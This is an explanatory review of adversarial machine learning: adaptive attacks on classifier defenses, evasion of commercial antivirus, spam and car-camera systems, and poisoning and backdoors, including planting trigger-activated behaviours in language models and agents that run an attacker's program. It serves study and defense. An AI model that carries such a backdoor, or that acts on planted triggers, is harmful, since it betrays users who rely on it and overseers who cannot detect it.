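An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense it targets. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that hardly any defense papers tested one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen defenses from recent leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one with existing techniques, although almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. Many designers had reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, without changing it to suit theirs.

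One defense, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then made the output jump, which made the gradient useless to attackers. Its designers reported 50.0 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near each image, and accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. The combination did far worse than adversarial training alone because the attack used in training had been too weak to find good adversarial examples.

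Another defense added noise to each image and rejected the image if the network's scores changed suspiciously. It reportedly detected 71.4 percent of attacks. Ordinary attacks are easy to catch this way because they leave the network's confidence in its answer unusually high or its answer unusually easy to change. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of a real image from another class. After they also accounted for the noise, the defense detected none of their attacks.

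A standard automatic test is useful for catching weak evaluations and comparing similar defenses, even though Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that need no tuning, one looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and one uses no gradients. An image counts toward a classifier's score only if all four attacks fail, so blocking just one of them does little to raise the score.

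RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found with another attack. The two figures can differ. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, a method called MeanSparse seemed to raise a network's accuracy under attack from 42.67 to 44.78 percent. An attack adapted to MeanSparse reduced that to 42.25 percent, slightly below the original figure.

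### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench gets 93.6 percent of unaltered images right, and 75.28 percent under AutoAttack with ε at 8 steps. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5 percent of unaltered images right, but such classifiers get almost none right under this kind of attack. The 75.28 percent may be slightly too high because the top classifier also uses MeanSparse. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place to a network by Bartoldson and colleagues, which reached about 74 percent without MeanSparse.

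Either figure is a large improvement on Mądry's 44 percent, but reaching it took a great deal of computing. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* notes that the best results often come from very large networks trained by industry laboratories. The leading CIFAR-100 network trained on 50 million synthetic images, about a thousand for every real one. The basic method has changed much less. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still builds on adversarial training, and calls a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered images a common trade-off.

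Bunzel argues that this loss of accuracy on unaltered images is usually hard to see because papers don't report how accurate an ordinary network would be. On average, 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were 12 points less accurate on these images than the best ordinary classifier. The gap shrank to about 7.6 points when Bunzel compared each one with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design. For the ten most robust ImageNet classifiers, the gap with the best ordinary classifier was 13 points.

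People do better than any of these networks on attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. From this small test, they estimated that people would get about 90 percent of attacked images right. On pictures this small, some attacks had changed what the image appeared to show, so the original label no longer fit. Bartoldson and colleagues also projected that the accuracy of larger networks trained on more data would level off near 90 percent. If 90 percent is the realistic limit, the best networks, at about 75 percent, are about 15 points below it.

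### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still disagree about why networks have this weakness. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT argued that networks rely on patterns that people don't notice but that do help predict the label. They called these patterns non-robust features because small changes can reverse them. To test the idea, they altered pictures slightly so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then labeled the altered picture "cat". Nearly every label looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified well over half of ordinary test pictures correctly. It must have learned from the small alterations, since the visible objects would have misled it.

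Another explanation is geometric. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues at Google trained a network to separate points on two spheres, one inside the other, in 500 dimensions. The network made almost no mistakes on random points, yet nearly every point was close to one it misclassified. They proved that any classifier with even a small error rate on this task would have the same problem.

Suppose a classifier mislabels 1 percent of noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, and its boundary near the picture is roughly flat. By the formula for randomized smoothing, the boundary is then only 2.33σ from the picture, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. A typical noisy copy is about 55σ away, because the noise adds up over 3,072 color values. An attacker who knows the right direction therefore needs a change only about one twenty-fourth as long as typical random noise, which fails to fool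 the classifier 99 times in 100.

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the problem might be too little data. They analyzed a simple case in which one training example is enough for good ordinary accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

These explanations are compatible, and each accounts for something the others don't. Non-robust features explain why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data learn similar patterns. They also explain why robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images, since those networks can't use patterns that would have helped. They don't explain why people ignore the same patterns. Geometry explains why a low error rate gives so little protection, but the number of dimensions can't be the whole cause, because adversarial training greatly improves robustness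 without changing it.

The success of synthetic images supports the data explanation, though the returns seem to diminish. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found that ten times as much data reduced attack success by about 3.2 percent on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by about 13.4 percent. It tested masks, blurring and other changes that don't rely on gradients, so it is only indirect evidence about PGD.

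### Whether small changes are the right test

In another 2018 paper, Gilmer, Goodfellow and three colleagues questioned whether research on tiny changes to images had much to do with security. They looked for realistic situations in which an attacker must start from a given picture and make only changes that people won't notice, but found no convincing example. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and someone posting a banned picture can crop it or add a border without minding if viewers can tell.

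They also pointed out that an attacker who is free to choose the picture can look for one that the classifier already gets wrong. Adversarial training can make such pictures easier to find. On CIFAR-10, the most robust classifier gets 6.4 percent of unaltered images wrong and the best ordinary one 0.5 percent, so an attacker facing the robust classifier has about 13 times as many misclassified images to choose from.

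The usual reply, given by Carlini and colleagues, is that small changes are a minimal test. The fixed budget also let researchers show that dozens of published defenses did not work, and researchers later used the same adaptive approach to test defenses for chat models. These are good reasons to test a defense with small changes, but much weaker reasons to deploy a robust classifier, especially where attackers can choose their own pictures and every lost point of accuracy affects ordinary users.

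## Attacks on deployed systems before 2022

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for someone with a reason to make imperceptible changes to an image, but they had few real attacks to examine. The record before 2022 contains a handful of frauds and acts of abuse, a larger number of attacks by researchers on commercial products, and many laboratory demonstrations by researchers on models they had trained themselves. Only the frauds and abuse show how attackers behave when they have something to gain. The attacks on commercial products show what was possible, and the laboratory results may not apply to deployed systems.

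### Abuse and fraud

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter. Users soon got it to post racist and abusive messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after it had tweeted more than 96,000 times. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, classifies the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay as poisoning. In its account, users of the message board 4chan exploited a "repeat after me" command, the offensive language entered Tay's training data, and Tay later used it unprompted with other people. Microsoft's Peter Lee did not explain in his apology how the attack worked, and PCWorld reported only that many people believed the "repeat after me" theory. Messages that Tay repeated on command are not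 evidence that its model had changed. Unprompted abuse is better evidence, but without Microsoft's records, outsiders can't tell how much Tay had learned from its users in less than a day.

Bursztein (2018) wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 but did not report whether any of them worked. Biggio and colleagues had thought that a poisoner would have trouble getting wrong labels into the training data, but a spammer who controls enough of the receiving accounts can supply the labels. Bursztein recommended limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, comparing every new classifier with the old one, and testing it on a fixed set of curated examples. Like the Berkeley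 group's test for SpamBayes, the last two measures would probably catch broad damage more easily than damage to a few messages.

In another apparent poisoning case, from 2020, someone uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a site that security companies use to share suspicious files. Several companies began classifying the copies as ransomware, although most of the copies would not run. MITRE lists the uploader as unknown, and it isn't clear what anyone gained.

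According to MITRE, starting in 2018, two people in China used other people's identities to open accounts in a local government's tax system, then sent out invoices from a fake company and collected $77 million. They had bought personal details and high-quality face photographs on the black market. Software turned the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and modified phones passed these to the face verification service as if they came from the camera. The classifier matched the faces correctly, but the service accepted a fake video as a live person.

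From October 2020 to December 2021, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California under stolen names. He wore wigs in the photographs on his forged driver's licenses, then wore the same wigs in the selfies he sent to ID.me, the company that checked applicants' identities. The selfies matched the licenses because both showed him, but the match did not verify that he was the person named on the license. He collected at least $3.4 million before investigators caught him.

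### Researchers' attacks on products

In *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the Australian security company Skylight Cyber described its analysis of Cylance's antivirus program, which used a neural network to judge files. Skylight Cyber chose the program because it was well regarded and anyone could get a copy. The program's detailed log showed each file's score, from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most benign, and its files contained the model in encrypted form. The researchers, who described themselves as far from AI experts, found that the model reduced each file to 7,000 features, many of which depended only on which strings of text the file contained.

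Skylight also found a short list of programs that Cylance had exempted from its usual verdicts, including a popular video game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained its main model to favor the game, so they bought the game and added its text to the end of malicious files. The score of one hacking tool rose from −852 to 999. When they added the text several times, 88.54 percent of 384 malicious files passed as benign. This was essentially a good word attack that used text from a game instead of innocent words.

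Skylight published the attack on July 18, 2019, without telling Cylance first (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*). Cylance said the attack succeeded 50 percent of the time in its own tests. Three days after publication, it released a patch that looked for tampering and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, and it declared the problem fully fixed. But the CERT Coordination Center judged in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that attackers could almost certainly still bypass the product by manipulating the remaining features. In September, Skylight reported that the attack still worked on the home edition.

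Researchers at Silent Break Security had no copy of the model behind Proofpoint's email filter, but in 2019 they noticed that the filter left its scores in the headers of emails. They collected the scores for many messages they sent through the system and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then searched the imitation for words that raised or lowered the score, and used these to write malicious emails that the real filter scored favorably. This resembles the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues, but that attack used only labels, which reveal less than numerical scores.

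Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rates the problem as low severity, at 3.7 on a ten-point scale. The company pointed out that the copied score was an intermediate one that did not directly decide what to block, that it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and that most customers also used a newer engine that scored mail differently for each recipient. The last point is a good one because personal filters had also been harder to beat in the spam experiments. Proofpoint told customers how to stop bounce messages from leaking scores and how to remove scores from headers. Neither Proofpoint nor MITRE gives a success rate for the attack, so it is hard to judge whether the low rating was right.

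Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports two ways to fool a Tesla's cameras. An image made the car turn on its wipers in dry weather, and stickers on the road made Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, steer into the oncoming lane. The researchers reverse-engineered the car's software to study how it processed images, but an attacker could use either method without hacking the car.

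Tesla replied that the wiper test had used a television placed directly in front of the windshield, a situation no driver would encounter. It also said the lane attack was not a real-world concern, because drivers can take over at any time and should always be ready to. This argument is reasonable for a system with an attentive driver, but it would not apply to a car that drove itself. In the same project, the researchers broke into the car's computers and steered it with a video game controller. Tesla treated that as an ordinary software vulnerability and said it had fixed the main flaw before receiving the report.

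The security company McAfee designed stickers in the laboratory that made its own classifier misread traffic signs. It then tried them on two 2016 Teslas with cameras from Mobileye, a supplier to many carmakers. McAfee had no access to Mobileye's model, but the stickers also worked on it almost immediately, and the cameras read a 35 mile-per-hour limit as 85. The researchers kept removing stickers to see when the attack would fail, and found that a single two-inch strip of black tape lengthening the middle bar of the 3 was enough to cause the misreading. The car began to accelerate toward 85, and the driver braked.

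McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem in the fall of 2019, months before publishing. Neither announced plans to fix the existing cars, although a newer Mobileye camera resisted the attack in limited tests. Mobileye argued that the tape could also fool a person and that the camera was meant to assist a driver (Beene, 2020, *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*). The car accelerated only if the driver switched on cruise control in a particular way, and McAfee called the work "highly academic" for the time being.

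### Printed glasses and stop signs

An attacker who alters a digital file controls every pixel exactly, but a printed object has to work through a camera, in changing light and from different angles. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed colored patterns on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition networks. They had full access to the networks and used gradients to choose the colors. To make the patterns survive printing and movement, they optimized each one over several photographs of the wearer, favored smooth areas of color, and avoided colors the printer could not reproduce.

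In these tests, wearers escaped recognition in at least 80 percent of images. Impersonating a specific person was less reliable, with success rates from about 16 to 100 percent depending on the wearer and the target. The researchers had trained the networks on small groups of people and took the photographs indoors, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work against a camera at an airport.

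In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues used black and white stickers to make a classifier label a stop sign as a 45 mile-per-hour speed limit sign. They optimized the stickers over pictures taken from many distances and angles. The classifier produced the intended wrong label for every picture in stationary tests, and for 84.8 percent of the video frames they sampled from a moving car. The car only carried the camera, though MIT Technology Review later described the work as tricking a self-driving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, and they gave it pictures already cropped to the sign.

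Jiajun Lu and colleagues at the University of Illinois had argued in 2017 that such signs posed little danger to moving cars. In their tests, altered signs fooled a network only from some distances and angles, and an approaching car's camera captures a sign from many. When an early version of the sticker study appeared, they tested its signs on two standard object detectors, which have to find a sign in a whole scene before labeling it, and the signs fooled neither detector. Eykholt's group then designed stickers specifically to fool a detector, which missed the stop sign in about 85 percent of frames in an indoor video.

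The two groups had tested different systems, and both sets of results seem sound. Stickers can work from many angles if designed to, but those made for one kind of system may fail on another. In 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues published tests on commercial cars that support this. Some published attacks worked every time on a particular car, but overall success was much lower than the original papers suggested, partly because many cars keep a sign in memory after detecting it once.

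### Whether real attackers compute gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritized defenses against adversarial machine learning. Their evidence included 100 phishing pages that had evaded a detector. The researchers, who came from universities and industry, urged others to consider the cost of an attack when choosing a threat model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) states their claim more cautiously, saying that they could not identify any attacker who computed gradients.

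The known cases fit the claim well. The frauds relied on stolen photographs, video software and wigs, and the spammers clicked a button. Even researchers often did not need gradients. Skylight had a copy of the Cylance model and still only pasted in text, and McAfee's carefully designed stickers were unnecessary. Criminals can also pay others to do the work. Bursztein described underground services that test a malicious file against all the major antivirus programs, and others that disguise files until they pass.

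But gradient attacks on commercial systems were possible. In 2021, researchers at the security company Kaspersky trained an imitation of one of their own malware detectors, used its gradients to alter malicious files, and got most of them past the real detector. MITRE's testers fooled a commercial face identification service with a printed pattern optimized on a substitute model. Such results may be harder to repeat elsewhere. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that attacks on live cloud services work less well than research papers suggest, because common experimental mistakes inflate the papers' results.

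An attacker who doesn't use gradients may still search systematically. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. Hiding the gradient would not stop this attacker, or one who uses a strip of tape. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument therefore supports studying low-effort attacks, but it doesn't justify assuming that a model is safe if its gradients are secret.

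It is much harder to say how common any of these attacks were. Of the first 18 case records in MITRE's catalog, 12 are exercises by researchers and 6 are incidents. Two of the six, a misconfigured server and a malicious software package, did not involve fooling a model. These counts may not reflect how common real attacks were, because researchers build their reputations by publishing attacks, while criminals have reason to keep quiet and their victims may prefer to. MITRE (2023) describes the Chinese tax fraud as a case that someone submitted, so the catalog depends at least partly on what people choose to report.

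The details in such records can also be wrong. MITRE says the Cylance bypass worked because the list of exempted programs overrode the main model. Skylight's researchers say they thought imitating an exempted program would be too hard, and used the list only as a clue to what the main model favored.

Successful evasion is especially likely to go uncounted, because a spam message designed to evade a filter looks much like one the filter missed by chance. Attackers who used gradients would compute them on their own machines, and the finished file may not show how they chose the changes. The record is therefore good evidence that simple attacks often suffice, but only weak evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. Google noticed the four attempts to poison Gmail's filter partly because they were so large, and might have missed slower attempts.

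## Backdoors and poisoned web data, 2017 to 2026

The poisoning attacks of the 2000s exploited systems that kept learning from incoming mail or traffic. Training a deep neural network could take weeks on many machines, so many users paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a trained network and adapted it. This gave attackers other openings. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) asked what a dishonest trainer could do to these users.

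Their attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network misbehave when a chosen trigger appears. The trigger can be anything the network can learn to recognize in the input. In their first experiment, it was one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit. They copied some of the training images, added the pixel, changed the labels to the digit they wanted, and trained the network on the copies along with the originals. They trained a separate network this way for each of the 90 pairs of true and false digits. Each network gave the false digit at least 99.9 percent of the time when the pixel was present. On ordinary digits, its error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the altered copies.

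A customer who tested the network on held-out images before accepting it would not find the backdoor. The corner pixel is dark in every ordinary image, so the hidden rule never applies during the test. A dictionary attack on a spam filter, by contrast, causes errors on ordinary mail that the owner soon notices.

Gu and colleagues also trained a traffic sign detector to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign if it carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. The detector misclassified about 90 percent of stop signs with the square this way. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for a detector trained without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. An attacker who controls the training can choose almost any sticker,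 whereas Eykholt's group had to compute stickers that would fool a network trained without a backdoor.

Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor. When the researchers retrained the American detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs, it got 74.9 percent of clean signs right but only 61.6 percent of those with the trigger. Amplifying the units that responded to the trigger before handing over the network lowered accuracy to 45.1 percent on signs with the trigger and 68.3 percent on clean signs. Because accuracy tests could not find backdoors, researchers began looking for ways to detect them in finished networks. The US government later funded this work through a program called TrojAI.

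### Poison with correct labels

The trainer in these experiments could choose the labels, but someone who only posts pictures online usually can't. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) showed that such an attacker may not need to control the labels.

Suppose the attacker wants a network to mistake one particular picture of a fish, t, for a dog. The attacker starts with an ordinary picture of a dog, b, and looks for a picture x that minimizes

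‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of values that the network's next-to-last layer produces for x. The first term brings f(x) close to the values for the fish, and the second keeps x looking like the dog to a person, so an honest labeler calls it a dog. To fit that label, training moves the boundary between dogs and fish so that x falls on the dog side. The fish picture has nearly the same internal values, so it usually ends up on the dog side too, without the attacker having to alter it.

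Shafahi and colleagues tried this on a network in which training adjusted only the last layer. For each of 1,099 target pictures, they added one poisoned image to 1,800 training images, and the attack worked every time. Accuracy on other pictures fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, so a defense that rejects training examples for lowering overall accuracy, like the Berkeley group's for SpamBayes, would probably miss the poison.

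The perfect score depended partly on the setup. Only the last layer was trained, and it had more weights (2,048) than there were training images, so it could fit every label exactly. The attacker also knew the fixed layers, which is realistic when a company adapts a public network. When training could change all the layers, the network learned to represent the poison as an ordinary member of its labeled class, and the decision boundary hardly moved. The attack then needed about 50 poisons per target and succeeded up to 60 percent of the time. That network had started from pretrained weights, but *MetaPoison* (2020) demonstrated correctly labeled poisons against networks trained from scratch.

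An obvious defense is to remove unusual examples before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, found that such filters stopped many published attacks, but only because those attacks had not been designed to evade them. Their own attacks, which were designed to pass the filters and made up 3 percent of the data, raised the error rate from 3 to 24 percent on a collection of email and from 12 to 29 percent on film reviews.

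*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) explains that these filters assume poison lies far from clean data, and that attackers can get around them by placing poisoned examples near one another. For example, a filter that discards any message with no close neighbors in the training set would catch one strange message. But if an attacker sends 50 near-copies, each has 49 close neighbors, so the filter keeps them all.

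### Buying a piece of a dataset

Nearly all of the hundreds of papers on poisoning written by 2023 assumed that the attacker could get examples into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses and captions, because storing and sharing the pictures would be expensive and might violate copyright or privacy. Each user downloads the pictures later. By then, some of the domain names may have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose which pictures its addresses return.

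"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" (2023) estimated that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. To test whether so small a share could do harm, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy and trained a model on it. They left the captions unchanged because an attacker could not alter them. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60 percent of trials.

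Carlini and colleagues also bought some expired domains and, without serving any pictures from them, counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. In one dataset, only one domain had both a new owner and different pictures, and the new owner was just showing advertisements.

Cryptographic hashes can prevent this attack. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes a hash for each picture, and the user discards any download that doesn't match. Six datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers, and the most popular download program got an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

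Checking hashes also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes its pictures. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A matching hash shows only that a picture is the one the maintainer saw, so it doesn't help if the data was already poisoned by then, which is the main worry with text that developers collect from the open web.

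### The 250-document study

Language models get most of their training, called pretraining, from such text. Yiming Zhang and colleagues had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 percent of it. For a large model, an attacker would have to write an enormous amount of text to reach that share, so the danger seemed to shrink as models grew. In October 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reported that attackers need nearly the same number of poisoned samples as models grow. The researchers pretrained models of four sizes from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter (adjustable weight).

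The researchers planted a harmless behavior, in which the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally otherwise. Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, the trigger phrase, and several hundred random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in total.

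With 100 documents the attack failed, but 250 were enough at every size, although their share of the training text varied more than twentyfold:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

At Zhang's 0.1 percent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model.

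Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing how unpredictable the model's text was with and without the trigger. On their scale, a rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the successful attacks ended with rises of more than 200. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, whatever the model's size.

Further experiments gave similar results for other behaviors. In one, the researchers resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that adapts a model to a task. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests that came with a trigger. When they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, they needed about the same number of poisoned ones.

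The study does not show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial chatbot. The largest model was small by current standards, and gibberish is an easy behavior to plant. Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. More clean pretraining slowly weakened the German backdoor. The researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, and Anthropic thought that doing this would be a bigger obstacle for real attackers than the number of documents.

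### Why a count and not a percentage

Attackers in the 2000s needed an amount of poison proportional to the training data. Ruining SpamBayes took about 1 percent of the training mail, and misleading the PCA detector took several percent of extra traffic. These attackers were contradicting honest data about ordinary words and ordinary traffic, so they needed more poison when there was more honest data. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, occurs in almost no clean documents, so those documents contain hardly any evidence against the hidden rule.

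SpamBayes would treat an invented word this way. If the word appears only in the attacker's spam, its score before the correction for rare words is 1, the maximum, no matter how much other mail there is. The correction depends on how many messages contain the word, so an attacker needs a certain number of messages rather than a certain share of the mail. Language models learn in a more complicated way, and clean text might still dilute the poison somewhat. Souly and colleagues suggested that larger models might offset that dilution by learning from fewer examples.

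Two theoretical papers are consistent with some of these findings. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied general damage instead of backdoors and found that a model's loss of quality on clean text rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculated how strong a trigger must be when the poisoned share is π. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) for a linear classifier, but only as π^(−1/4) for a simple network that learns its own features. If the share falls by a factor of 10,000, the linear classifier needs a trigger 100 times as strong, and the network needs one only 10 times as strong. This helps explain why small shares can work, but it does not predict that a constant number of poisoned examples will suffice, because the trigger must still get stronger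 as the share falls.

### Replications and limits

Most follow-up experiments have poisoned fine-tuning, which is much cheaper to study than pretraining. The number of poisoned examples has generally mattered more than their share of the data, but the number needed varies a lot between behaviors. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) puts the threshold near 50 examples for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a reliable backdoor took 23 examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion, so larger models may need less poison. In *SilentCall* (2026), which covers 161 attempts to make an agent misuse its software tools, no attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data.

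Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many planted web comments would reach a training set. They found comments on 3.4 percent of the crawled pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those passed developers' filters for low-quality pages. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13 percent of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. That is feasible for a spammer with automated tools, but far more work than writing 250 documents. The number of pages needed may be higher still, because the researchers did not post on real websites, some of which would have blocked them.

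Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that the rewriting removed gibberish poison like that in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived.

The researchers also trained models on comments that favored one company over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, comments making up 0.1 percent of the training text raised the preference for the favored company by 19 percentage points. Post-training on clean data reduced that increase to 2.6 points, and larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones.

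Hu, Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which tested a more dangerous behavior. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, then used clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's program when a file path contained a certain company's name. Given 32 tries per request, the smallest model (600 million parameters) did this at least once for 13.1 percent of requests, and the largest (4 billion) did so for 92.7 percent. The trends may differ because ordinary chat examples in post-training could weaken a general preference but are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

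This attack would probably have needed more than 250 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used a rare string of characters as the trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was only 10.5 percent. In a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4 percent. Those documents were short and contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the 250-document study. A similar amount of poisoned text had reliably made a model without post-training produce gibberish, but here it only occasionally made a finished agent take a harmful action. Even a rare success could matter to an attacker if many people use the agent. Because developers cannot be sure that their training data are clean, Hu and colleagues recommended checking an agent's commands before they run.

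## Research communities, competitions and government programs, 2004 to 2022

In the early 2000s, the researchers who attacked learning systems worked in several fields and met at different conferences. Graham-Cumming presented his attack on POPFile at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. The Conference on Email and Anti-Spam began that year, and Lowd and Meek presented their good word attacks there in 2005. The first theoretical papers on evasion appeared at a data mining conference, while the attacks on worm detectors were presented at security conferences. Chan and Lippmann (2006) introduced a journal's special topic on machine learning for computer security, a field that by then had two edited books and two workshops. Most of that work was about using learning to detect attacks rather than about attacks on learning systems.

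The Berkeley group that published the 2006 taxonomy included both security and machine learning researchers. Fabio Roli's group at Cagliari came from pattern recognition, where it had studied how to combine classifiers. In 2007 Richard Lippmann and Pavel Laskov organized a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. According to the abstract of *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, they wanted to start a dialog between the two fields and find out whether learning could work at all against an adversary. They then edited a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, which included the longer taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues. In their call for papers, they asked about trade-offs between accuracy and robustness, a topic that image researchers took up a decade later.

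The annual workshop AISec began in 2008 alongside a major security conference. Doug Tygar of Berkeley gave an invited talk there in 2010, and Huang and colleagues expanded it into their 2011 overview. They defined adversarial machine learning as the study of "effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent", so they saw studying attacks as a way to build better defenses.

People also moved between the groups. Blaine Nelson, who had helped poison SpamBayes at Berkeley, joined Laskov in Tübingen and worked with Battista Biggio of Cagliari on the 2012 attack against support vector machines. That September, 29 researchers, including Biggio, Nelson, Laskov, Lowd, Tygar and Brückner, met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science meetings. Participants worried that security staff were reluctant to rely on systems whose decisions they could not interpret, and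 called for benchmarks of an algorithm's security, according to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security*. In the manifesto from the meeting, Joseph, Laskov and colleagues also called for provable guarantees. They listed computer vision, especially for identifying people, among the areas outside computer security where similar problems might arise.

### Deep learning researchers join

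After 2014, computer vision became the field's main subject, and many newcomers did not know the earlier work. The spam research was over ten years old by 2015, but Bruce Draper, who managed a large US government program on the problem, said in the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems* that the first academic papers had appeared around that year.

No reliable count of publications covers the whole period. Biggio and Roli's figure of more than 150 papers covers only two years, and *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) estimates the number of new defenses against adversarial examples at "hundreds" a year. Both figures suggest the field grew very quickly.

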